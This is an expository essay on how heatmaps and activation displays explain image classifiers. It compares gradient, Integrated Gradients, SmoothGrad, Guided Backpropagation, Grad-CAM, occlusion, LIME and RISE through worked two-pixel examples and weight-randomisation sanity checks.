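# Heatmaps and activation displays as explanations of image classifiers: what they can and cannot establish

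## What the displays show and what people claim from them

An image classifier is a neural network that takes an image and gives a score to each of a fixed set of labels, such as "Siberian husky" or "espresso". A training procedure adjusts millions of numerical weights until the scores fit a large collection of labelled photographs. People can learn little from reading the weights, so researchers have built tools that show a classifier's workings as pictures. A *heatmap*, or saliency map, colours the parts of an image that counted towards a score. An *activation display* shows what makes some internal part of the network respond. Developers use both to look for faults and biases. Some also make the much stronger claim that these pictures are evidence that a system deserves trust.

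### From pixels to scores

A photograph enters the network as a block of numbers. In a small example from Stanford course notes, the image is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with red, green and blue values for each pixel. The first layer slides a set of filters across this block. Each filter is a small patch of weights, and at every position the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values under them and adds up the results. Each filter produces one grid of numbers, so twelve filters produce twelve grids. Further steps set the negative numbers to zero and shrink the grids. Later layers apply new filters to the output of earlier ones, and a final layer combines the results into one number per label.

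The numbers a classifier computes between its input and its output are *activations*. An activation is the strength of a unit's response to a given image. A unit may be a single neuron or a whole *channel*, which is the grid that one filter produces. A channel shows where in the image its filter responded and how strongly.

The number that each label receives at the end is its *class score*, or logit. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of label *c* is exp(*S_c*) divided by the sum of exp(*S*) over all labels. Explaining a label's score is different from explaining its probability, because the probability can rise when other labels' scores fall, even if the label's own score stays the same. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the raw scores for this reason.

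Most heatmaps start from a *gradient*, which measures how fast the score for one class would change if each pixel in an image became very slightly brighter. In Google PAIR's 2022 interactive article *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency*, readers first try a cruder test: they cover one patch of the photograph at a time with a black box and watch whether the classifier's answer changes. Computing the gradient avoids this repetition, since one backward pass through the network gives a value for every pixel. Simonyan and colleagues coloured each pixel by the size of its gradient and expected the brightest pixels to lie on the object.

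### What a user of these tools sees

*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) presents the Deep Visualization Toolbox, which shows live webcam video next to every activation in one layer of a network. The fifth convolutional layer, for example, appears as 256 small grey squares, one per channel, each a grid of 13 by 13 values that change with the scene. When the user selects a channel, the toolbox enlarges it and shows three sets of nine pictures: synthetic images optimised to excite the channel (feature visualisations), the patches of training photographs that excited it most, and the same patches processed to bring out the parts responsible.

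The user then experiments by holding things up to the camera, moving them or covering them. Yosinski and colleagues found a channel that responded to human faces, a cat's face and lions' faces in a photograph, although none of the network's 1,000 labels is "face".

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) combines activation displays and heatmaps in one interface. Its main example uses the classifier GoogLeNet and a photograph of a Labrador retriever. The paper treats a layer's activations as a cube, with two dimensions for position in the image and a third for channels. The interface represents each channel with a feature visualisation instead of an index number, and many of these icons resemble a floppy ear, a snout or fur. Pointing at a position shows the labels it supports most. Pointing at a channel lays a heatmap of its activations over the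 photograph, and clicking on the channel shows which channels in earlier layers contributed to it. A reader can therefore trace a path from fur and ears to "Labrador retriever".

Later dashboards keep this form but include more interpretation. Serre Lab's *LENS Project* is a website with a page for each of the 1,000 labels of another classifier, ResNet50. Each page shows the ten most important "concepts" for the label, with an importance score for each. The concepts for "espresso" include black coffee, foam, latte art and the handle of the cup, which the site marks as a bias. An importance of 30% means the concept contributes 30% of the class score summed over all the images that received the label.

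*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to search a network's units by text, so that no one has to inspect them one by one. SemanticLens collects the images that activate each unit most and passes them through a second network that relates images to text. A user can then type a word and find the units whose images match it.

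### Five claims about a dog on snow

Imagine a photograph of a husky standing on snow. A classifier labels it "husky", and the heatmap for that label shows the dog in bright red and the snow in dark blue. Someone who studies the picture, perhaps with a few activation displays open beside it, might go on to assert any of these, roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. The region with the dog affected the "husky" score of this photograph.
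2. The classifier relies on the dog's appearance, and not on snow, when it labels huskies.
3. This channel detects dog faces.
4. The classifier will still answer "husky" if the dog stands on grass, and will not if the snow is empty.
5. The classifier is sound.

Even saying that one region affected one score goes beyond what the colours show, because the effect depends on how the region is changed. A gradient measures the effect of tiny changes in brightness, and covering the dog with a black box can give a different answer. The choice of label matters too. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, find no consensus on what such maps are for, and distinguish the question "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?". Highlighted fur may help explain why the label is husky and not shih-tzu, but be irrelevant to why it is a dog and not a cat. Rudin (2018), in *Stop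 Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, printed two heatmaps of the same husky photograph, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". They look essentially the same, although a viewer who saw only the husky map would have taken it as a reason for that label.

To claim that the classifier relies on the dog's appearance, one has to infer which property of the highlighted region it uses and assume that it does the same on other photographs. The red area contains the dog's outline, fur texture, eyes and colour, and the map does not separate them. Rudin objects that knowing where a network is looking does not tell us what it does with that part of the image. Nor does a map of one photograph show how the classifier treats others. Google PAIR trained a classifier of cats and dogs on photographs in which half the cats carried a watermark, and it seems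 to use the watermark on some images and the animal on others. A map that highlighted only the animal in one cat photograph would therefore prove little about what the classifier uses in general.

The claim that a channel detects dog faces rests on a different display. It does not imply the claim about reliance, because a channel could detect dog faces and still hardly affect any score. A detector should respond when a dog's face is present and not otherwise, and a panel of the nine patches that activate the channel most establishes neither. In the toolbox of Yosinski and colleagues, one channel's top nine patches were all dog faces, yet the channel also responded to flowers on a blanket. When Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) announced their article on Google's research blog, they wrote that their earlier techniques could show "what individual neurons in a network do". The article itself is more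 cautious and reports neurons that respond to mixtures, such as cats and cars.

A second gap lies between what a unit responds to and what the classifier does with the response. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues, mostly from language models, that researchers often report evidence of association in the language of cause and effect. The distinction applies readily to image classifiers. A panel of photographs can show that a channel is active when dog faces are present, which is an association. The claim that the classifier uses the channel to arrive at "husky" is about what would happen to the score if someone altered the channel, and no number of photographs can settle it.

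Anyone can check predictions about the dog on grass by running the classifier on new photographs, but the display didn't include any of those photographs. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) reports a user study in which heatmaps helped people learn some of the features a network was sensitive to, but gave them very limited help in predicting its output on new images.

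Soundness is the hardest claim to support because it means that faults are absent, including those nobody thought to look for. Dreyer and colleagues list "Is my model relying on valid information only?" among the questions SemanticLens can answer, and a yes would require ruling out reliance on any invalid information. They address this difficulty by sorting a model's concepts into valid, spurious and unexpected ones, so that a user at least learns where the surprises are. Their institute, Fraunhofer HHI (2025), says in its announcement that the method can help close the "trust gap" between AI and well-understood technical systems, and compares a network with an Airbus A340-600, which has more than four million parts. But engineers know what a wheel is for because they designed it, whereas the description of a network's unit comes from the images that activated it most strongly, and such a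 description would have left out the flowers on the blanket.

### The links between a display and a claim

All five claims depend on the same conditions: the display must reflect the model, the person must read the display correctly, and what holds for the images inspected must hold for others. A claim about a single photograph doesn't need the last condition, but few people who open a dashboard want to know about only one photograph.

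The husky heatmap can fail at each point separately. If the heatmap algorithm mostly traces edges, as Rudin says saliency maps tend to do, it would highlight the dog whatever the classifier was doing, because the dog has sharp edges and the snow has few. The display would then not reflect the model.

Suppose instead that the map marks the right region, but the classifier relies on the coat's grey and white colour. A viewer who concludes that the classifier recognises the shape of a husky has misread a correct map. Google PAIR built a similar classifier, which told cats from dogs by the animal's colour. Its heatmaps marked the face and body, roughly the regions a person would hope it used.

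Suppose a heatmap correctly shows that a classifier relied on the dog in a photograph that the dog mostly fills, and the viewer reads the map correctly. If the classifier relies on the snow in pictures where the dog is small and far away, the general claim that it relies on the dog itself is still false.

Olah and colleagues end their article by raising the same kinds of doubt about their own interfaces. They ask whether current attribution methods (the algorithms behind heatmaps) can be trusted, and whether a neuron keeps its meaning from one image to another. They add that an interface should not mislead its users about the model. Fixing one of these problems does not fix the others. For instance, a clearer interface makes a heatmap easier to read but does not correct it if it is wrong.

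### Faithfulness and plausibility

Two words keep the quality of a display apart from its appeal. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define *faithfulness* as how accurately an explanation reflects the true reasoning process of the model, and *plausibility* as how convincing the explanation is to people. They wrote about language processing, but the terms fit image classifiers equally well. With the husky there are four possibilities:

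| | Heatmap lights up the dog | Heatmap lights up the snow |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier uses the dog** | faithful and plausible | unfaithful and implausible |
| **Classifier uses the snow** | unfaithful but plausible | faithful but implausible |

A heatmap shows the viewer which part of an image is highlighted, but not whether the classifier is good, which is what the viewer wants to know. If the dog is highlighted in a photo of a dog in snow, the classifier and the heatmap may both be good or both be bad, and people tend to accept the reading that fits what they already believe (confirmation bias). If the snow is highlighted, the heatmap may be most useful, because it exposes a fault in the classifier, but a viewer could also dismiss it as a failure of the heatmap.

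Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. They also argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

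Showing that users perform better with an explanation than without it also doesn't establish that the explanation reflects how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

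The same reasoning limits what we can learn by checking a heatmap against the object's position. Simonyan and colleagues entered their maps in a 2013 contest for locating objects in photographs. Their error rate was 46.4%, better than the 50.0% of their entry from the year before, which had used training data with the objects' positions marked. So the maps do contain information about where objects are. But a faithful map of a classifier that used the snow would miss the dog, and would score poorly in such a contest even though it correctly showed what the classifier used.

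Rudin points out that no explanation can be perfectly faithful, because one that matched the model completely would be the model. She concludes that for high-stakes decisions people should use models simple enough to need no separate explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg start from much the same premise but draw the milder conclusion that researchers should ask how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and the available tests are proxies that rest on different assumptions.

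## How a heatmap is computed and what its colours mean

Attribution methods give each pixel or region of an image a number, which the heatmap shows as a colour. The definition of this number varies between methods, so two heatmaps of the same photograph can differ even when both are computed correctly. This is easiest to see with a classifier small enough to work through by hand.

### A classifier with two pixels

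Suppose an image has only two pixels, with brightness x₁ and x₂ between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and the score for some label is

f = min(x₁ + x₂, 1)

The score rises with the total brightness until it reaches 1, and then stays there. The image (1, 1), in which both pixels are white, has a score of 1.

The gradient at this image is (0, 0) because the total brightness is 2, well past the point where the score stops rising, so darkening a pixel slightly doesn't change the score. Hiding one pixel by turning it black doesn't change it either, because the other pixel keeps the score at 1. Hiding both lowers the score to 0. Integrated Gradients, which compares the image with an all-black one, gives (0.5, 0.5).

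These results are all correct, but they measure different things. The score is insensitive to small changes, neither pixel is necessary, and the two together account for the whole score. The gradient's zeros therefore don't prove that the pixels played no part. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a network of this kind to show that gradients and one-at-a-time hiding can both miss inputs that have *saturated* the score, meaning they have pushed it to a level where further evidence adds nothing. The same could happen with a husky photograph if the ears alone, or the snout alone, were enough for the label.

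### Methods that use gradients

Let S(x) be the classifier's score for the chosen label on image x. If the classifier were linear, the score would be a weighted sum of the pixel values, S(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, and the size of each weight would show how much its pixel counts. Real classifiers are not linear, but Simonyan and colleagues approximate the score near a given photograph by a linear function. Its weights are the gradient:

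wᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ

A colour photograph has three of these values per pixel, for red, green and blue. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value of the three.

*Gradient times input* multiplies each gradient by the pixel's own value, giving xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ. In a linear classifier this product is exactly what the pixel adds to the score, so a black pixel with a large weight contributes nothing. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that the method implicitly compares the image with one whose values are all zero. The method does not help with saturation, because any number times a gradient of zero is zero.

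Integrated Gradients makes the comparison explicit. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, have the user choose a *baseline* b, an image that stands for the absence of any signal. The method fades gradually from the baseline to the photograph, averages the gradient over all the stages, and multiplies the average by the distance each pixel has moved:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ gᵢ(b + t(x − b)) dt, where gᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ

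In the two-pixel example, both pixels brighten together from 0 to 1. The gradient is (1, 1) during the first half of the fade, while the total brightness is below 1, and (0, 0) during the second half. The average gradient for each pixel is therefore 0.5, and multiplying it by the pixel's change in brightness, which is 1, gives each pixel 0.5.

These numbers add up to the difference in score between the photograph and the baseline, a property called *completeness*. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, so Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to check that the total is approximately equal to that difference.

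Infinitely many ways of dividing one score among thousands of pixels satisfy completeness, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*. Integrated Gradients moves all the pixels from the baseline to their actual values at the same relative rate. The Shapley–Shubik method, an older rule from economics, switches them on one at a time and averages over every possible order. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two on the score min(x₁, x₂), with the input (1, 3) and a baseline of zeros. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while Shapley–Shubik gives half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result to the other seems "somewhat subjective".

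They also argued that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its type to satisfy certain axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and prove uniqueness from other sets of axioms. Such a proof shows that anyone who accepts the axioms should use the method, but not that the method answers a particular user's question.

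*SmoothGrad* deals with a different problem. Plain gradient maps of photographs often look like scattered specks. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, moved in small steps from a photograph to a noisy copy that looked identical to a person. The gradient at a single pixel fluctuated sharply along the way, although the classifier's answer stayed correct throughout. They therefore average the gradient over n noisy copies:

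SmoothGradᵢ = (1/n) × Σ gᵢ(x + noise)

Noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and using more than 50 noisy copies of the photograph made little visible difference. These results were judged by eye, since no correct map exists to compare with. The resulting numbers describe a set of images similar to the photograph, not the photograph alone.

*Guided Backpropagation* changes the backward pass. Classifiers contain many *ReLUs*, steps that set negative numbers to zero. In an ordinary gradient computation, the signal travels back through a ReLU only if the ReLU's input was positive. Guided Backpropagation also blocks the signal wherever the signal itself is negative. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains that, as a result, a pixel stands out only if a path of active units connects it to the output and every derivative along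 that path is positive. Wang and colleagues consider it a clear drawback that the method cannot identify evidence against a label. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced the method to visualise what the higher layers of a network represent, which is not quite the purpose of heatmaps of class scores.

The result is no longer the gradient of the score, and it can depend on how the network is built. The two-pixel score can be written as 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) or as ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Both versions give the same score for every possible image, but at (1, 1) Guided Backpropagation gives (0, 0) for the first and (1, 1) for the second. The next section covers whether its pictures depend on what a network has learned.

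### Grad-CAM

The gradient methods above work at the level of pixels. Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works with the channels of the last convolutional layer, where units respond to larger things such as parts of objects but the network still keeps track of position. It has four steps:

1. Run the photograph through the network and record each channel's grid of activations, Aₖ. In the network VGG this grid has 14 by 14 cells.
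2. For each channel, compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell, and average over the cells. The average, αₖ, is the channel's weight.
3. Multiply each grid by its weight, add up the grids, and set negative totals to zero: L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ).
4. Enlarge the result to the size of the photograph.

The second step takes an average, so each channel has one weight for the whole image, even if its activity raises the score in one corner and lowers it in another. The third step removes evidence against the label, so a region that counts against "husky" looks the same as one that is irrelevant to it.

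### Methods that hide parts of the image

*Occlusion* is the covering test described earlier, and an early example appears in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). The number for a patch is the fall in the score:

S(x) − S(x with the patch covered)

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) ran a version that slides a 64-by-64-pixel square over the photograph in steps of 8 pixels. If the square stays inside the frame, it has 441 positions on a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, and the classifier has to run once for each. Covering one patch at a time can miss evidence that appears in two places, as the two-pixel example shows. LIME and RISE avoid this by hiding many parts at once.

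LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first divides the photograph into *superpixels*, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It then makes many copies with a random selection of superpixels greyed out, and records the probability p that the classifier gives the label on each copy. Finally it looks for a simple formula that predicts these probabilities. If zᵢ is 1 when superpixel i is visible and 0 when it is grey, LIME chooses the weights wᵢ that minimise

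Σ π(z) × (p(z) − Σ wᵢzᵢ)²

The outer sum runs over the copies, and π(z) gives more influence to copies closer to the original. LIME allows only a few nonzero weights (ten in one of the paper's photographs), and the picture usually shows the superpixels with positive weights. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if the classifier is highly non-linear even near the photograph, there may be no formula of this type that is faithful to it.

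With two pixels there are only four possible copies. If all four count equally and the formula may include a constant, each pixel gets a weight of 0.5. The copy with both pixels hidden is the furthest from the original, and as its influence shrinks towards zero, so do both weights. The weights LIME assigns can therefore range from 0.5 down to almost 0, depending on a distance setting that the heatmap does not show.

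RISE, the method that Petsiuk and colleagues propose, darkens random parts of the photograph with masks M. A pixel's importance is the average score over the masks that leave it visible:

RISEᵢ = E[S(x ⊙ M) | Mᵢ = 1]

where x ⊙ M is the photograph after masking. Each mask starts as a grid of 7 by 7 cells, with an even chance for each cell to be on or off, and the program enlarges it to a smooth pattern and shifts it by a random amount. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per photograph for one network and 8,000 for another. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) likewise describes the values, if one ignores the smoothing, as the mean prediction when a given pixel is included.

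In the two-pixel example, every mask that keeps either pixel leaves the score at 1, so RISE gives (1, 1). A third pixel with no effect on the score would get 0.75, because three of the four ways to mask the other two leave the score at 1. An irrelevant pixel can therefore have a RISE value well above zero, and only the differences between pixels are informative.

The table puts each method's question next to its answer for the image (1, 1).

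| Method | Question | Two-pixel answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast does the score change if this pixel changes very slightly? | (0, 0) |
| Gradient times input | How far would the score fall if this pixel went to black and the gradient stayed the same? | (0, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients | What is this pixel's share of the change in score as the whole image fades in? | (0.5, 0.5) |
| SmoothGrad | What is the average gradient over noisy copies? | about (0.0002, 0.0002) with 20% noise |
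| Guided Backpropagation | How strongly does this pixel raise the score along paths where every step is positive? | (0, 0) or (1, 1), depending on how the network is built |
| Grad-CAM | How active, at this position, are the channels that tend to raise the score? | none, as there are no channels |
| Occlusion | How far does the score fall if only this patch disappears? | (0, 0), or 1 for a patch covering both |
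| LIME | What weight does this patch get in a simple formula that predicts the output when patches disappear? | (0.5, 0.5) if all copies count equally |
| RISE | What is the average score when this pixel stays and others disappear at random? | (1, 1) |

### Choices that change the picture but not the classifier

Two people can use the same method on the same classifier and photograph and still produce different heatmaps, for example because they chose different baselines. Integrated Gradients multiplies by xᵢ − bᵢ, so a pixel that matches the baseline gets zero however the classifier uses it. Smilkov and colleagues describe the equivalent problem for maps multiplied by the image. If black has the value 0, a black ball on a white background will never be highlighted, even when the classifier correctly recognises it. With a white baseline, the ball could be highlighted but the background could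 not. In the two-pixel example, a mid-grey baseline of (0.5, 0.5) already has a score of 1, and Integrated Gradients gives (0, 0).

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no signal, such as a black image or pure noise, though black may give cleaner pictures of edges. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that users choose a baseline by deciding what they want to measure differences against. This seems the better guide, although it means that no baseline is right for every purpose. Methods that hide regions require the same decision, because a region can be made black, grey or blurred. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that each option can introduce false evidence. For instance, the classifier may classify an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background as a balloon.

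The remaining choices affect only how the numbers are turned into colours. Many methods give both positive and negative numbers, and a heatmap can show the two in different colours or show only their size. A dark ball on a bright background tends to have a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background a positive one, so for photographs the sign may have more to do with lighting than with evidence for or against the label. Smilkov and colleagues found that ignoring the sign gave clearer maps for everyday photographs, but that the sign was meaningful for handwritten digits, which are always white in the collection they used. The choice can also affect whether two maps count as similar. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared maps from a trained network with maps from partly scrambled copies of it, and some pairs had a clear rank correlation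 when signs were ignored but a correlation near zero when they were kept.

*Normalisation* rescales each map to a fixed range, such as −1 to 1. This makes maps easy to display side by side but removes the absolute size of the attributions. If one photograph's attributions add up to 10 and another's to 0.01, both maps can look equally vivid. Adebayo and colleagues normalise their maps this way. They acknowledge that this hides the completeness property of Integrated Gradients, but they do not expect it to affect how people perceive the maps.

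A few pixels often have far larger values than the rest, which can make the map almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore *clip* the values at the 99th percentile. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, about 500 pixels then have the same brightest colour, even if some of their original values were many times higher than others.

Heatmaps also have no standard colour scale. In one figure by Selvaraju and colleagues, red marks evidence for the label in the Grad-CAM panels and blue marks it in the occlusion panels. Sundararajan and colleagues use green for positive values and red for negative values on a photograph of a retina, but red for positive values when they explain a text model. A reader who assumes red always means the same thing will read some heatmaps backwards.

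A Grad-CAM map also has to be enlarged to fit the photograph. A grid of 14 by 14 cells contains 196 numbers, and each cell covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels in a photograph of 224 by 224. Enlarging the grid to that size produces 50,176 numbers by interpolating between neighbouring cells. This interpolation creates the smooth contours that seem to follow a dog's head, but it adds no detail finer than the original grid. RISE maps are smooth for a similar reason, because their masks start from an even coarser grid.

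Each method has a recognisable look, partly because of such choices. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) describes Grad-CAM's areas of warm and cold colour, LIME's separate highlighted sections, and Guided Backpropagation's outlines, which seem to trace mostly the edges of important features.

### How much the methods disagree

The differences are large on real models too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites an earlier comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means both methods ranked the features in the same order and 0 means the rankings were unrelated.

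Closely related methods agree much better. *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026) compares three methods on models that take brain scans, rather than everyday photographs, as input. The correlation between Integrated Gradients and gradient times input was at least 0.96 in every configuration. The correlation between Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient was as low as −0.35, so inputs that ranked high on one tended to rank somewhat lower on the other. This pattern fits the formulas, since Integrated Gradients and gradient times input both multiply by the input and the plain gradient does not. The paper rightly treats the high agreement as consistency between two similar calculations, not as evidence that either is faithful.

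*Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) compares families of methods on tasks built from logical rules, where some inputs are irrelevant to the answer. It measures how strongly the attributions of irrelevant inputs correlate with the inputs that the rules use. The correlation was high for nearly all methods that send a signal back through the network, intermediate for methods related to Grad-CAM, and lowest for methods that hide inputs. The paper links this order to how much of the model's interior each family uses, but adds that the correlation is hard to interpret because it might reflect something real inside the model.

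Methods from different families sometimes agree. Selvaraju and colleagues report that their Grad-CAM map of a cat, in a photograph of a cat and a dog, was very similar to the occlusion map, but they compared the maps by eye and for only one photograph.

Heatmap methods must be compared on the same model, because heatmaps can legitimately differ between models. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, trained several kinds of network to predict how authentic an image would seem to people. Heatmaps were mostly stable when they retrained the same kind of network, but agreed only weakly between different kinds, even where the predictions were about equally accurate. The different kinds of network may have relied on different parts of the images.

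Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements between heatmaps of the same model to five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, the baseline, the path from baseline to image, which altered images count as nearby, and how the method assigns credit back through the layers. They conclude that it is usually a mistake to ask which of two maps is correct. This seems right as long as nobody has said what the map is for. But someone who wants to know whether the model would still output "husky" without the dog can find out by covering the dog (for one choice of cover), and not from a plain gradient. Disagreement between two maps is therefore weak evidence that either is faulty, but it is a good reason to find out what each one measures.

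### Where, but not what

Even with a well-chosen method and careful display, a heatmap has only one number for each place, so the husky map could not separate the dog's outline from its fur or colour. Occlusion removes all three at once when it covers the dog. A gradient has separate values for red, green and blue, but most heatmaps merge them. Keeping them separate would still not isolate texture or shape, which are patterns across many pixels.

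In *MorphoSHAP*, Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) assign scores to shapes instead of pixels, square patches or superpixels. They argue that those three units each produce a different explanation, and that none of them has to match a meaningful structure. Their method divides an image into nested shapes, describes each by size and geometry, and estimates its contribution by replacing shapes with grey. It might report that a large elongated structure supports the label with a value of +0.41. This describes the important region better than a coloured patch does. But greying out an elongated shape also removes its colour and texture, so the result does not establish that the classifier responded to the elongation.

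Heatmaps also don't show how parts of the image jointly affect the score. Take a second two-pixel classifier with the score max(x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0). At (1, 1) its score is again 1, but hiding either pixel now takes the score to 0, because this classifier needs both pixels where the first needed only one. Integrated Gradients gives (0.5, 0.5) for both classifiers. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between inputs or the logic that the network uses.

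Some image properties have no location. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No selection of superpixels can explain that label, because the tone is everywhere. Lighting is similar, and here a heatmap can mislead. Suppose a classifier's score is the average brightness of the n pixels in a photograph. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives each pixel the value xᵢ/n, where xᵢ is the pixel's brightness, so the heatmap is a dimmer copy of the photograph. A white dog on a dark floor would be highlighted, although the classifier cannot recognise dogs. The plain gradient is 1/n at every pixel, so its map is a single colour, which at least suggests that location is irrelevant.

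## Does the heatmap depend on what the model learned?

Suppose someone replaces every weight in the husky classifier with a random number, erasing everything it had learned about dogs. If the heatmap for "husky" still shows a red dog on blue snow, the original heatmap was no evidence that the classifier had learned to recognise dogs, because the same picture appears without any learning. Adebayo and colleagues built two tests on this idea, and researchers still use them widely.

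### Scrambling the weights and the labels

In the first test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, starting with the layer that produces the class scores and working down until no learned weights remained. After randomizing each layer, they recomputed the heatmap for the same photograph and label. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photograph collection. They also ran a version that randomized a single layer at a time and left all the others intact, to find out which layers a heatmap depends on. They repeated the procedure on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing.

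In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of all the training images and trained a new network until it reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. A network can only do this by memorising, and on new images it did no better than guessing. They then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a heatmap of a CT scan looks the same whether the network was trained on real or randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

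They compared maps using four measures of similarity. Two were rank correlations between the pixels, one using the signs of the attributions and one ignoring them. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two pictures and gives 1 if the pictures are identical. The fourth compares the directions of the maps' edges. When they compared gradient maps with pure noise, all four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero, so a clearly positive value is not due to chance.

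Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights did, so Adebayo and colleagues count both methods as passing. Guided Backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map to get finer detail. Their maps showed no change however many layers were random. For one X-ray from a contest to estimate children's bone age, the Guided Backpropagation maps from a trained network and a completely random one were virtually indistinguishable. Training on shuffled labels did change the Guided Backpropagation maps of digits, but most of each digit still received positive values, so a casual viewer would probably have accepted them.

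Grad-CAM passed, but not clearly, because on Inception v3 its SSIM stayed about as high as that of the two methods that failed.

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized, and the unsigned correlation stayed high. The signed correlation, however, fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Randomization had mostly changed the signs of the values, which a heatmap of absolute values does not show.

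### Why an untrained network can outline a bird

An *edge detector* marks sharp changes in an image's brightness, using no classifier and no training. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with several heatmaps of the same photographs and found that some of the heatmaps looked strikingly similar to it, especially those from Guided Backpropagation and its variants.

Part of the reason lies in how convolutional networks are built. Adebayo and colleagues work it out for a network with a single filter, and a row of pixels is enough to show the effect. Let the pixels be 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, so that a dark stretch meets a bright one. Give the filter two arbitrary weights, 2 and −1. Each unit then computes twice one pixel minus the next and passes the result through a ReLU, and the score is the sum of the units. Inside the dark stretch a unit gives 0.4 − 0.2, and inside the bright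 stretch 1.8 − 0.9, both positive. Only the unit at the boundary is negative, at 0.4 − 0.9, so the ReLU switches it off. Ignoring the ends of the row, the gradient is 1 for pixels inside either stretch, −1 for the last dark pixel and 2 for the first bright one. The edge stands out although nobody trained the filter. (This particular filter misses edges that go from bright to dark, but a real network has many filters.)

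Adebayo and colleagues say only that a similar principle might hold for deeper networks. An earlier version of their work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), conjectured that simple features from a network's lower layers dominate the heatmaps, and that the architecture strongly shapes those features before any training. This can't be the whole explanation, because plain gradient maps of deep networks did change.

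Integrated Gradients and gradient times input both multiply gradients by the image, which is a simpler reason for their heatmaps to resemble it. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by random numbers instead of a gradient, the image's structure still dominated the result.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, a reply to the earlier version, showed that the way the maps were compared added to the effect. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives each of them exactly zero in any network, and these shared zeros inflate the unsigned rank correlation. Two sets of random positive numbers correlate at more than 0.8 if half their entries are zero in the same places. When they left out the black pixels, the correlation between maps from the trained and random networks dropped to around 0.4. Multiplying the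 same digit by two unrelated sets of random numbers gives about the same correlation (0.424), so the digit itself accounts for what remained. When they kept the signs, the original correlation fell to zero. They add that they have not shown Integrated Gradients to be trustworthy, only that this experiment did not show it to be untrustworthy.

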